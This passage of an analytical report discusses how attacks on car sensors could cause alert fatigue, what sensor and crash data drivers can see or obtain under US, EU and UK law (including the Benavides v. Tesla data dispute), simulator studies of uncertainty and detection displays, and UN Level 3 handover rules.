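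Repeated alerts lower trust only if the driver also regards them as pointless. A carmaker's statistics would count them all as hits, but trust depends on the driver's own count. If 100,000 minutes of driving produce 99 useful alerts and 999 false ones, 9% of the alerts are useful. Another 100 provoked by an attacker lower this only to 8%. With a much better detector that gives just ten false alerts, the same 100 provoked alerts lower the share from 91% to 47%. An attacker therefore has most to gain against a good detector, as drivers may already be ignoring a bad one.

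At an hour's driving a day, 100,000 minutes takes four and a half years, and few attackers would be that patient. They wouldn't need to be, because drivers don't keep track of alerts for that long. In a month with 30 hours of driving, the good detector would give about two useful alerts. If the driver judges by that month alone, ten provoked alerts are enough to reduce the share of useful alerts to about 15%.

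Next, the pointless alerts must make the driver ignore a later one that matters, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Random collision alarms lowered compliance, but the students in Meyer's study kept responding to bad warnings, and participants who had frequent false alarms in the gauge experiment still acted on 93% of the real ones. Each participant took part in only one experiment, so the results are weak evidence about a habit that builds up over weeks and has to last until the driver needs the alert.

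Finally, for repeated warnings to cause harm, ignoring the alert must be dangerous. If the car stops steering when the message appears, the driver will soon notice, whatever they think of the message. The risk is greater when the car keeps steering from a poor camera image. Even then, a driver who has lost faith in the system may be watching the road more closely, and one who has switched off lane centring in annoyance is already steering, so the system can't steer them along a false lane line. They would be worse off if they also turned off emergency braking out of annoyance.

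The argument is plausible, but each step depends on conditions that may not hold, and none of the experiments described so far tests all of it. Lees and Lee tested how pointless alarms affect compliance, but they used collision warnings and involved no attacker. The studies of drivers under attack mostly exposed them to each attack once. Ban and Jeon did repeat their attack messages, but they required a response to every one, so participants were not free to stop paying attention.

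## What sensor data can drivers see while driving, and what can they get afterwards?

While driving, drivers see status messages and, in some cars, a drawing of the vehicles and lanes the software has recognised. They sometimes see live camera images, mostly when parking, and almost never see the sensors' measurements. After a drive, an owner may be able to get fault codes, saved video and, if there was a crash, a short record of speed and braking. The data that would best show whether someone had blinded or deceived a sensor are the hardest to get, because the car often deletes them immediately or the carmaker keeps them to itself.

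### Four layers of data

| Layer | What a driver sees in motion | How a blinded front camera would appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Status icons and messages** | Nearly always available | As a warning, if the car detects the problem |
| **Drawn scene** | In some cars, usually while assistance is on | As missing vehicles or lane lines |
| **Live camera images** | Reversing views and, in some cars, side views | As a washed-out picture, if the screen shows that camera |
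| **Raw measurements and confidence values** | Distances from parking sensors, and little else | Not at all |

Messages differ in how much they explain. Honda's camera temperature message identifies both the sensor and the cause. Nissan's "Camera Blocked" message names the sensor, but its "Poor Visibility" message doesn't. Tesla's "Camera blocked or blinded" names the sensor but covers many causes, while "FSD Degraded" identifies neither the sensor nor the cause.

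Even drivers who read the manual carefully may not know which messages to expect. Tesla's *About Self-Driving* explains that a car's features depend on its market, production date, software version and hardware, and refers owners to the version of the manual on the car's touchscreen. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* cautions that cruise control may brake unnecessarily, for instance because it has detected a vehicle in the next lane on a curve. This is useful to know beforehand, but it doesn't tell drivers why the car has just braked.

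Parking sensors come closest to giving drivers a raw measurement, since many cars display the distance to an obstacle. But the distances can disappear without explanation, as they did when Yan and colleagues jammed a Tesla's sensors.

### A drawing of what the software has accepted

The drawn scene, with small grey cars moving along painted lanes, shows the software's estimate of what is around the car rather than raw sensor data. The software has to detect an object, check that the detection is good enough to keep, and pass it to the display, which draws a standard model of a car or a person in the estimated position. An object can drop out at any of these steps.

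Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car at 100 km/h approaches a stopped lorry in glare. The software calculates a confidence score for a vehicle ahead and draws one on the driver's screen only when the score reaches 0.5. The scores, taken half a second apart, are 0.2, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6. The driver sees an empty lane on the screen for the first three readings, and the car has travelled about 42 metres since the first reading when the lorry appears. Displaying the scores would have shown the driver earlier that the detection was uncertain.

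Tesla's FSD beta software began drawing objects it could not identify as a pile of debris in version 10.69.2, according to *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, from the enthusiast site Not Tesla App. This shows the driver that the car has detected something, though the shape on the screen won't match the object. The site adds that the drawings don't correspond one-to-one with what the car can detect and use, although Tesla keeps the two closely linked so that drivers understand what the car perceives. The car may therefore be reacting to an object that doesn't appear on the screen.

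Different attacks change such a drawing in very different ways. Jamming the radar can make the vehicle ahead vanish, as if it had driven away, and a false stop sign can appear as a real one. If an attack falsifies only the distance to the car ahead, the display may draw that car in the wrong place, and a driver would have to judge the error from a picture a few centimetres wide. Drivers can spot all three by comparing the screen with the road, but they have to look back and forth between them. The next section discusses whether drivers with such a display take over any better.

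### Video in the driver's view

Laws on screens in cars mostly target entertainment. In the United States, states set much of the law. California's Vehicle Code bans video screens that show entertainment or business applications where the driver can see them, but exempts maps, vehicle information and displays that supplement the driver's view forward, behind or to the sides for manoeuvring. Federal rules require new light vehicles to have a reversing image. They have also long required ordinary outside mirrors, so a camera could supplement a mirror but not replace it. NHTSA's voluntary 2013 distraction guidelines recommend locking out video unrelated to driving and limiting on-screen tasks to those a driver can complete in glances of no more than two seconds each and 12 seconds in total.

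The EU leaves most rules about what drivers may look at to national traffic law. A 2008 recommendation from the European Commission advises carmakers to disable distracting video while the car is moving, or put it where the driver can't see it. UN Regulation 46, which the EU and the UK both apply, allows a camera and monitor to replace a mirror if the image meets the regulation's requirements.

Britain has the clearest list of what a driver's screen may show. Under Regulation 109 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, a screen in the driver's view may show only information about the state of the vehicle, its location and the road it is on; images that help the driver see the road next to the vehicle; and information that helps the driver reach the destination. A 2022 amendment allows other content in cars that the government has listed as automated, while they are driving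 themselves.

A sensor-fault message or a drawing of nearby traffic clearly fits these exceptions. It is less clear whether a continuous live picture from the front camera does. In California it might count as supplementing the view forward, but a court could ask whether a driver at 110 km/h needs it for "manoeuvring". The British exception for the road next to the vehicle suits a reversing camera better than one pointed 200 metres ahead. These rules don't prevent a carmaker from showing a small still image from a blocked camera once the car has stopped.

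### What a crash recorder keeps

Most cars contain an event data recorder, usually part of the airbag controller. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data and saves them only when a crash passes a set threshold or an airbag fires. Investigators use the saved data to reconstruct speed, braking and throttle position just before impact.

US rules have required recorders to keep five seconds of data at two readings a second. In 2024, NHTSA decided to raise this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the change. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. The rule applies only to cars that have a recorder, and carmakers had warned that they might disable some recorders if they could not redesign them in time. A safety group opposed the delay, saying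 that the upgrade needed little more than software changes and some memory. NHTSA estimates that the upgrade will cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle.

In an attack like those described earlier, where a patch moves a car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds, an old recorder would record two readings and a new one, with its higher rate, about nine. The longer window could also show whether a driver who crashed after a late alert had begun to brake before the alert.

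No recorder of this kind stores the camera image. According to an NHTSA comparison of recorder data across carmakers, both the United Nations and SAE lists of data include the status of systems such as adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and lane-departure warning. A status field can show that emergency braking was switched on, but not whether a laser was shining into the camera it relied on.

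A recorder also misses most incidents that don't end in a crash. If a car brakes hard for a projected image of a pedestrian and nobody runs into it, the event may not reach the threshold for recording. Draft amendments to UN Regulation 160, the international rules on these recorders, would make a demand for emergency braking trigger a recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation. OICA and CLEPA's *UN R160* (2026), from the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, proposes recording drowsiness warnings from the ten minutes before a collision and distraction warnings from the last four. These records would help to show whether the car had warned the driver to watch the road, but not whether it had reported a blocked camera.

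Who may read the recorder depends on the country. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and anyone else may access them only under a listed exception, such as safety research that doesn't disclose the owner's identity. The EU requires the data to be anonymous and makes them available to national authorities for accident research. UN Regulation 160 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) leaves the tools and methods for retrieving the data to national or regional rules. An American owner therefore has a clearer claim to the data than a European owner.

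### Dashcams and diagnostic ports

Saved video can show things that a crash recorder can't. If a camera was blinded, its footage may be washed out at that moment. If a sticker or projected image fooled the software, the footage may include it, and an investigator could run that footage through similar software. Video doesn't show whether a radar was jammed or how the car's software interpreted the scene. A clip of a clear road is consistent with an attack on another sensor, an ordinary software error or no fault.

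Trouble codes read through the diagnostic port can confirm that a camera lost power or that the car registered it as blocked, if the car stored a code for that condition. A temporary message about glare may leave no code, and the car stores none for a spoofed sensor that passed its checks. An owner can also ask the carmaker for a report. Under EU and UK data protection law, people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. The copy can include data from the car only if the car uploaded it.

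### What the EU Data Act opens up

The EU's Data Act, which covers data from connected products, has applied since 12 September 2025, as CMS's *Vehicle data in the era of the Data Act* (2025) explains. It gives users of connected cars a right to data their car generates and lets them have it sent to someone else, such as an independent garage. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) explains how the law applies to cars. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

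Under the guidance, a carmaker must share raw and pre-processed data but need not share inferred data. Data count as inferred if processing has produced new information. A speed in km/h converted from a wheel sensor's signal is therefore pre-processed, while the detection of a cyclist ahead from several sensors is inferred.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Raw camera images and lidar points | Object detection and classification |
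| Radar signals before object detection | Predicted paths of other vehicles |
| Messages on the car's internal network | Risk assessments |
| Fault codes and warning lights | Emergency-braking and steering-assistance data, other than whether the system is active |

A driver can see the scene drawn on the screen but has no right under the Act to the detections behind it. The Act does cover the camera images, which the driver never saw. An expert could use those images to show that the camera was dazzled, but would need the detections to show that the car failed to detect a pedestrian.

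It is unclear whether a score for how much dirt or glare a camera image contains is shareable. The score describes the condition of a component, which the guidance treats as shareable, but a carmaker could argue that it is exempt because a proprietary image classifier inferred it. The guidance does not list this kind of score as either shareable or exempt. The resulting fault code is in scope however the score is classified.

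The right to raw images also covers only "readily available" data, meaning data that the carmaker obtains or could lawfully obtain without disproportionate effort. If the car processes an image and immediately deletes it, so that nobody can retrieve it, the carmaker has nothing to share. Cameras produce far more data than a car can keep or send, so most frames will be deleted this way. The European Commission encourages carmakers to make certain data retrievable because independent garages need them, but its examples are speed, acceleration, location and mileage, not camera images.

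Where the data exist, the Act requires the holder to supply them "without undue delay" and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time, but it sets no fixed number of days. The user must get data of the same quality as the carmaker has, free of charge. If a carmaker chooses to provide the data through the diagnostic port, under the guidance it can't require the user to buy a special tool or have advanced technical skills. A garage or other business that receives the data may have to pay reasonable compensation.

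A carmaker may withhold more than inferred data. It can require confidentiality measures before releasing trade secrets, withhold the data if the user doesn't agree to them, and, in exceptional cases, refuse access if disclosure would very likely cause serious economic damage. The Act also allows restrictions where access would undermine the product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. These limits don't affect dashcam video that stays on a drive in the car. According to the Commission's FAQs, as summarised in JD Supra's *European Commission clarifies key concepts of the Data Act in updated FAQs*, there is no "data holder" when only the user can access the data.

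US and UK laws on access to repair information are meant more for garages than for drivers who want to know what their car's sensors detected. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that gives owners and independent repairers access to data the car transmits wirelessly, if the data relate to diagnosis, repair or maintenance. In the UK, a 2023 competition order discourages carmakers from denying independent garages the technical information they need. Such laws can help an owner find out that a camera reported a fault, but it is not clear that a list of detected objects counts as repair data.

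### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car crossed a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and they needed the same data that a car's owner would want after such a crash.

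The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) shows how unevenly different kinds of crash data emerged. The most useful data were in a "snapshot", a package that the car's computer compiles after a crash and sends to Tesla. Tesla can turn it into an augmented video that marks what the car had detected and what it planned to do. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023.

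| Data | How they came to light |
|---|---|
| **Front camera video and diagnostic logs** | Tesla found them in its first search |
| **Further log data** | Tesla uploaded them after a joint inspection of the car's computers in October 2024 |
| **Snapshot** | The plaintiffs' experts recovered it from the car's computer |
| **Augmented video** | The plaintiffs' experts made it from the snapshot |

The snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along, but Tesla searched for it by two identification numbers, found nothing under either, and concluded that the car had never sent one. The car had marked its own copy for deletion once Tesla's computers confirmed receiving the upload, which is standard practice according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The plaintiffs could recover that copy only because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers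 for five years. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who objected to Tesla's suggestion of switching the unit on to see what it held, because doing so can start automatic software updates that might have overwritten the deleted files.

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) treats the episode as a cover-up, but Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld or destroyed data on purpose. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the material. Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". Their report also describes a Tesla engineer's testimony that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the server copy, so the judge's finding leaves some questions about what happened unanswered.

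In the recovered video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, those distances are about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from impact. If the car had braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, as soon as it detected the vehicle, it would still have hit it at about 15 mph. The plaintiffs claimed that log data would show the radar detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet. If they were right, the radar had an echo from the vehicle about two seconds before the video shows that the software had accepted it as an object. A driver warned at the time of that echo would have had just under two seconds to start braking and still stop in time.

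Tesla argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company's share of the damages came to $243 million. Tesla objected that the evidence about the missing data was prejudicial and irrelevant (Fortune, 2025), but Bloom upheld the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has since asked the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit to vacate it (Curley, 2026).

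Today's laws might not have given the plaintiffs the snapshot any sooner. Under US law, a car's owner owns the data that its event data recorder retains, but the snapshot was in a different computer. The EU Data Act would have covered the camera images and raw radar signals if Tesla could readily obtain them, but the detections marked on the video would probably have counted as inferred data, which the Act excludes. The plaintiffs could demand evidence in court, but they still needed a hacker, greentheonly, to extract the data. He says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash now.

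### Why carmakers limit access

Distraction is a good reason to keep raw data off the screen and simplify what a driver sees on the road, because a driver can't usefully read a stream of confidence values at motorway speed. But distraction doesn't justify refusing the driver the same data at home the next day.

Security is a stronger argument for restricting access. Carmakers challenged the Massachusetts law partly on the ground that open wireless access could help hackers, and in 2023 NHTSA first told them not to comply because someone might use such access to control steering or brakes remotely. Two months later it accepted that short-range wireless access could reduce the risk, since an attacker would have to be near the car. In comments to NHTSA on a crash-data rule, engineers from the standards body IEEE warned that outsiders could use the diagnostic port to copy or delete a crash record.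 They proposed encrypted keys that would prevent tampering but still give the owner access. NHTSA declined to adopt their standard because it was outside the rule's scope.

Carmakers also want to protect the software they have paid to develop. The *Automotive Sector Guide Data Act* (2025), an industry reading of the law, argues that they may exclude inferred and derived data. The European Commission largely agrees, but says the inputs remain in scope even when processing them was complex or expensive. The tyre makers' association welcomed the Commission's guidance but asked for a separate law on vehicle data to ensure fair competition, according to European Rubber Journal's *ETRMA welcomes EU guidance on vehicle data act, calls for ‘sector-specific’ leg* (2025).

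The trade-secret argument is strongest for source code, trained models and exact detection thresholds, and weaker for the results of a single drive. A carmaker could tell an owner that the car first detected a pedestrian 116 feet away, and whether it gave an alert, without revealing how its software recognises pedestrians.

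## Does showing drivers what the sensors perceive help them take over?

In several simulator experiments, drivers who saw a display of the system's uncertainty took over with more time to spare. The evidence for displaying the objects the car has detected is weaker. In a 2026 experiment, such a display made drivers feel more aware, but it is uncertain whether their takeovers improved.

Most of these experiments used fog, rain, heavy traffic or staged software errors, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. Their displays also showed the car's condition accurately, which a display may not do if it relies on software misled by an attack.

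### How sure the car is

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested drivers in a simulated automated car while they were busy with other tasks. Some drivers saw a schematic face with an uncertain expression whenever the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a longer time to collision than the others, and they knew more about the system's fallibility.

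Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, used seven bars to show the level of uncertainty. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers with the bars took over faster than drivers without them, even though they had spent longer looking away from the road. The drivers may have used the bars to judge when they could safely look away, which works only as long as the bars are right.

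Kunze and colleagues tested 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car, which drove at 70 mph on a motorway for 20 minutes while they did a visual search task on a tablet. One group also had an animated heartbeat in the instrument cluster. It quickened from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90, and the screen flashed red at each increase. In the thickest fog, the car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. The vehicle was then about 219 metres away, too far to see.

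| Average after the request | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortest time to collision** | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| **Strongest sideways acceleration** | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| **Time to first input** | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The difference in the last row was not significant, so quicker reactions probably don't explain the safer takeovers. The drivers with the heartbeat were better prepared. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request, their share of time looking at the tablet was 22 percentage points lower than in the 40 clear seconds before that, and they looked at the road more. The other group's attention did not change significantly, although they could see the same fog.

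The heartbeat followed the simulated fog exactly. A real car has to detect the fog first, and a slow detector would speed up the heartbeat too late.

### How close cruise control is to its limits

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a small dashboard screen with a yellow shape that moved and grew as the car approached the vehicle ahead. Dashed lines marked the limits of the cruise control's braking. Some of the 24 drivers had this display and the rest had none.

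In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and had no collisions, compared with five in the other group. But the display seems to have added early interventions without reducing the late ones. Drivers with the display made 16 early or cautious interventions in traffic, compared with six for those without it, while both groups made about the same number of last-moment interventions (18 and 17), with an average of 1.4 seconds left before a collision.

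Seppelt and Lee also simulated rain that made the radar lose the vehicle ahead for up to 5.3 seconds at a time. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a jammed sensor. The shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier. It froze whenever the radar lost the vehicle, then jumped to the correct position when the signal returned.

In the rain, the display made no significant difference to drivers' braking. Drivers in both groups tended to leave cruise control off, so they experienced few of the failures, and the result is only weak evidence about whether the display works. If someone attacked the sensors on a dry road, drivers would have no rain to prompt them to switch cruise control off, so the display could matter more.

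In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) tested 48 drivers in two experiments to compare continuous information with separate warnings. Drivers with continuous information used cruise control more appropriately and more often acted before a failure became serious. A display that combined sound and pictures worked better than either alone, perhaps because drivers can hear it while looking elsewhere. Continuous information may also cause less alert fatigue, since it doesn't depend on repeated alarms.

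### What the car has detected

Some current cars draw the surrounding traffic on a screen, which drivers have to compare with the road. A head-up display can instead place the information over the road. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. One group saw coloured boxes around detected objects, a second saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

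Each driver faced six silent failures, such as when the system did not respond to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. The displays showed these failures accurately, with either no box around the pedestrian or a planned path that ran into them, so a driver could spot the mistake by comparing the display with the road. The drivers had also practised with one such failure beforehand, so they knew what to look for.

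The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.6 points on a roughly seven-point scale, compared with no display. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered these ratings again.

The effect on takeovers is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each display's effect on successful takeovers into a direct part and a part that worked through awareness, with zero meaning no effect.

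| Display | Through awareness | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boxes** | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| **Planned path** | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| **Both** | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The part of the effect that worked through awareness was statistically significant for all three displays, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped by making drivers more aware. But the estimates of the direct effects are uncertain by about 0.7 either way, so the total effects are too imprecise to show that any display helped overall. Drivers also rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew whether they had noticed the hazard, so success may have raised the ratings rather than awareness leading to success.

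The definition of success was also generous. When a driver braked or steered, the simulator paused and skipped the rest of the event as if the driver had avoided the hazard. On average, drivers acted only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop under firm braking.

The zero result for the planned path differs from the result of an earlier experiment by Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023). According to Wang and colleagues, projecting the path onto the windscreen in that experiment improved drivers' responses to silent failures. The newer experiment had only 12 drivers for each display, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

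In Wang and colleagues' tables, drivers at night reported less awareness, succeeded less often and took over about 0.6 seconds later. These results contradict the "night-time vigilance effect" that the paper also discusses, in which drivers are more aware at night.

### Why the driver has to act

Many people in the online survey by Zhang and colleagues wanted the car to explain its decisions. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*. Thirty drivers each made three drives in a simulated car that could not steer around stopped vehicles. They heard no message about a vehicle ahead in one drive, a status update in another, and the update with a suggested action in the third. During each drive, they earned points for finding a letter on a touchscreen and lost points if they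 got too close to a stopped vehicle. The messages increased drivers' trust in the car and helped them do better at the touchscreen task.

The most helpful message may depend on the driver's experience. In *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design on Driver Takeover*, Xie and Yuan found that, with Level 3 automation, experienced drivers benefited most from information about what was around them and what it meant, while inexperienced drivers needed a different combination of information. A carmaker that tests its messages only on its own test drivers could therefore choose one that suits few of its customers.

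Explanations also take time to hear. At 150 words a minute, "Take over now, sunlight has blinded the camera" takes 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 89 metres. Putting "take over now" first lets the driver act before the explanation ends. But an attack as quick as the dirt-like road patch doesn't give the driver time to hear a sentence.

### More trust, or safer takeovers?

Researchers have often measured trust and takeovers in the same experiment, but the two don't always improve together.

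| Information | Trust | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain face** (Beller and colleagues) | Higher | Longer time to collision |
| **Seven bars** (Helldin and colleagues) | Lower | Faster |
| **Heartbeat** (Kunze and colleagues) | Rose and fell with visibility | Longer time to collision |
| **Boxes** (Wang and colleagues) | No significant change | Benefit uncertain |
| **Planned path** (Wang and colleagues) | Higher | No clear benefit |
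| **Spoken messages** (Petersen and colleagues) | Higher | Waiting counted as trust |

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) points out the conflict between the face display and the bar display. Both seem to have helped drivers take over, so a change in average trust is a poor measure of whether a display works.

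The heartbeat results are more useful because they show whether trust matched the conditions. People with the heartbeat trusted the car less as visibility fell, while those without it rated their trust about the same in clear air and thick fog.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, showing the planned path raised trust by about 16 points, and showing the boxes as well raised it by about 21. Trust averaged about 46 across all the drives. Yet the car missed hazards six times per driver, so drivers had little reason to trust it more. A clearly drawn path may make the car look competent, even when the path leads towards a pedestrian.

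Petersen and colleagues instead treated waiting longer before taking over as a sign of trust, and expected trusting drivers to come closer to hitting a stopped vehicle. This makes some sense when a car reliably announces every obstacle, and they wanted to let drivers concentrate on other work. But waiting longer would be dangerous in a car with a blinded or deceived sensor. A carmaker could report a rise in this kind of trust as a success even though a safety researcher would count the late takeovers as a failure.

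### Distraction and overload

The drivers with the heartbeat display reported significantly more effort than the others, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it. They spent about 12% of the time before the takeover request looking at it. Even in clear conditions, they completed fewer of the search tasks than the other drivers.

Checking the display makes Level 3 driving somewhat less convenient. It is a bigger problem at Level 2, where drivers may look at the display instead of the road. Drivers may also stop checking it over time. Kunze and colleagues cite work by Large and colleagues (2017) in which drivers who monitored an uncertainty display for a long period missed changes in it. A study with a 20-minute drive could therefore overstate the benefit of a display that someone will use for years.

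More information does not always help. Wang and colleagues suggest that the boxes and path together may have overloaded drivers, though they did not measure workload directly. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* cites an experiment in which showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. In another, colouring the objects the car had recognised improved situation awareness without changing trust or load. Both findings support showing what the car has detected rather than everything it predicts.

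### When the display shows a deceived car's view

An uncertainty display should work reasonably well against blinding. If glare or a laser degrades the camera image and the software detects this, the driver sees the uncertainty rise. A continuous display could also respond to a beam too weak to trigger an alert.

Deception is a harder problem because an adversarial patch can make the software assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so a display of that confidence may look normal throughout the attack. A driver who relies on the display to decide when to look away would then do so when they should be watching the road.

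Showing drivers boxes and planned paths would probably reveal some deceptions and hide others. The table's entries are inferred from how the attacks and displays work, not from tests with drivers.

| Attack | Boxes over the road | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| **Real object hidden** | The object has no box | May run into the object |
| **False object added** | A box surrounds empty road | May stop or turn for no visible reason |
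| **False distance to the car ahead** | The box may look right | May show too much room to stop |
| **False lane curvature** | The boxes look right | Leaves the real lane |

The last row suggests a possible defence against the dirt-like road patch. A path drawn several seconds ahead could bend out of the lane before the steering wheel turns. This would only help if the driver was looking at the path and understood that the car was about to follow it. A false distance is harder for the driver to notice, because the box is still drawn around a real car and only the distance assigned to it is wrong.

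An explanation can also be false. A car that brakes for a projected image could announce "pedestrian ahead", and a startled driver might brake harder instead of checking whether anyone is there. But unlike unexplained braking, the announcement would at least show the driver what the car was reacting to.

In a 2025 simulator study of a Level 3 car, Li and colleagues at Penn State tested explanations during attacks. Some drivers received explanations and others did not, and different drivers faced different types of attack. Each driver experienced more than one level of automation reliability. Preliminary results suggest that explanations improved situation awareness more for some attacks than for others. The published abstract doesn't identify those attacks or report takeover times, so the study does not yet show that explanations make takeovers safer.

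More such experiments may follow. *Injecting Conflict Situations in Autonomous Driving Simulation using CARLA* (2025) describes a simulator toolkit for comparing explanations. In its basic example, the car requests a takeover when its detection of the lane markings is uncertain. An attack on the camera could also cause this uncertainty.

### Showing that the sensors disagree

A car with several kinds of sensor could tell the driver when they disagree, but a display of overall uncertainty can hide this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack makes the camera software place the car ahead at 60 metres, while the radar correctly places it at 40. The typical error is 3 metres for the camera and 1 metre for the radar. A standard way to combine them gives the more precise sensor more weight:

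(60/3² + 40/1²) / (1/3² + 1/1²) = 42 metres

The typical error of the combined distance is then

1 / √(1/3² + 1/1²) = 0.95 metres

This is smaller than the error of either sensor, because the second formula uses only their usual precision and ignores the distances they have just measured. The display would therefore show high certainty while the sensors were 20 metres apart. To reveal the conflict, the software has to compare the gap between them with the gap that normal errors would produce:

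(60 − 40) / √(3² + 1²) = 6.3

A gap more than six times its typical size is very unlikely to be ordinary measurement error. The car could respond with a message such as "Distance uncertain, watch the car ahead". The driver can follow that advice without knowing which sensor is wrong.

A stray radar echo could falsely trigger such a message on a clear road. The message would also fail if an attacker made both sensors report the same false distance.

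None of the driver experiments described here included a display of disagreement. The closest was the shape in Seppelt and Lee's rain test, which froze and faded when the radar lost its signal. That is more informative than the empty lane on the jammed Tesla's dashboard, but a frozen shape shows an old distance. If the gap is closing at 5 metres a second, a shape frozen for 5.3 seconds is off by about 26 metres, so a driver who misses the fading colour could believe there is plenty of room.

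## What do the rules require of warnings, handovers and protection against interference?

The United Nations rules that apply in Europe and Japan require a car to warn its driver when it detects a blocked sensor. A Level 3 car must also keep driving while the driver takes over. The rules set no deadline in seconds for detecting the blockage. They also leave unclear whether a light aimed at a camera counts as a fault, bad visibility or a cyberattack, although the car's duties depend on which it is.

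Under these rules, an authority in one country approves a type of car before it is sold, and the other countries that apply the rules under a 1958 agreement accept its decision. The United States, China and Canada are not parties to that agreement, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Level 3: ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It took effect on 22 January 2021. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), raised the speed limit for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during an automatic stop.

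The car must continuously check itself for failures and loss of detection range. A car approved for 60 km/h must detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, and one approved for 130 km/h must detect them at least 150 metres ahead. If conditions shorten the range, the car must lower its maximum speed. According to the regulation's table, a range of 90 metres allows a speed of about 100 km/h.

When the car detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the requirements, it must immediately request a takeover with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include vibration. The car keeps driving meanwhile, and may not begin a minimal risk manoeuvre until ten seconds after the request began.

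An exception allows the car to begin stopping at once after a "severe" failure, but the loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. A car that loses one camera therefore normally has to drive on for the full ten seconds if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h it would cover 361 metres in that time, more than twice the required range of its sensors. It can drive on safely only if its other sensors can still detect the lane and the traffic, or if it slows down.

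Drivers typically take two to four seconds to make their first deliberate input, so ten seconds is ample for that. Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel ends the automation only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. Deliberate steering can also override the system.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes, in a safer place. If it can't detect the lane markings, it must follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road layout.

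The rules cover deception in much less detail than failure. One clause states that a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce" a hazardous event, and the carmaker must explain how the design achieves this. That could cover a false lane line or a hidden vehicle, but the clause contains no test for either. The car must log the reason for every takeover request. The list of reasons includes system failures and unplanned events, but has no entry for interference.

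A broader rule for automated driving, UN Regulation 185, will cover Level 3 and above. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, with a companion text for countries outside the 1958 agreement. According to Mondaq, the regulation requires a car to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", and the carmaker must support this with simulations, track tests and road trials.

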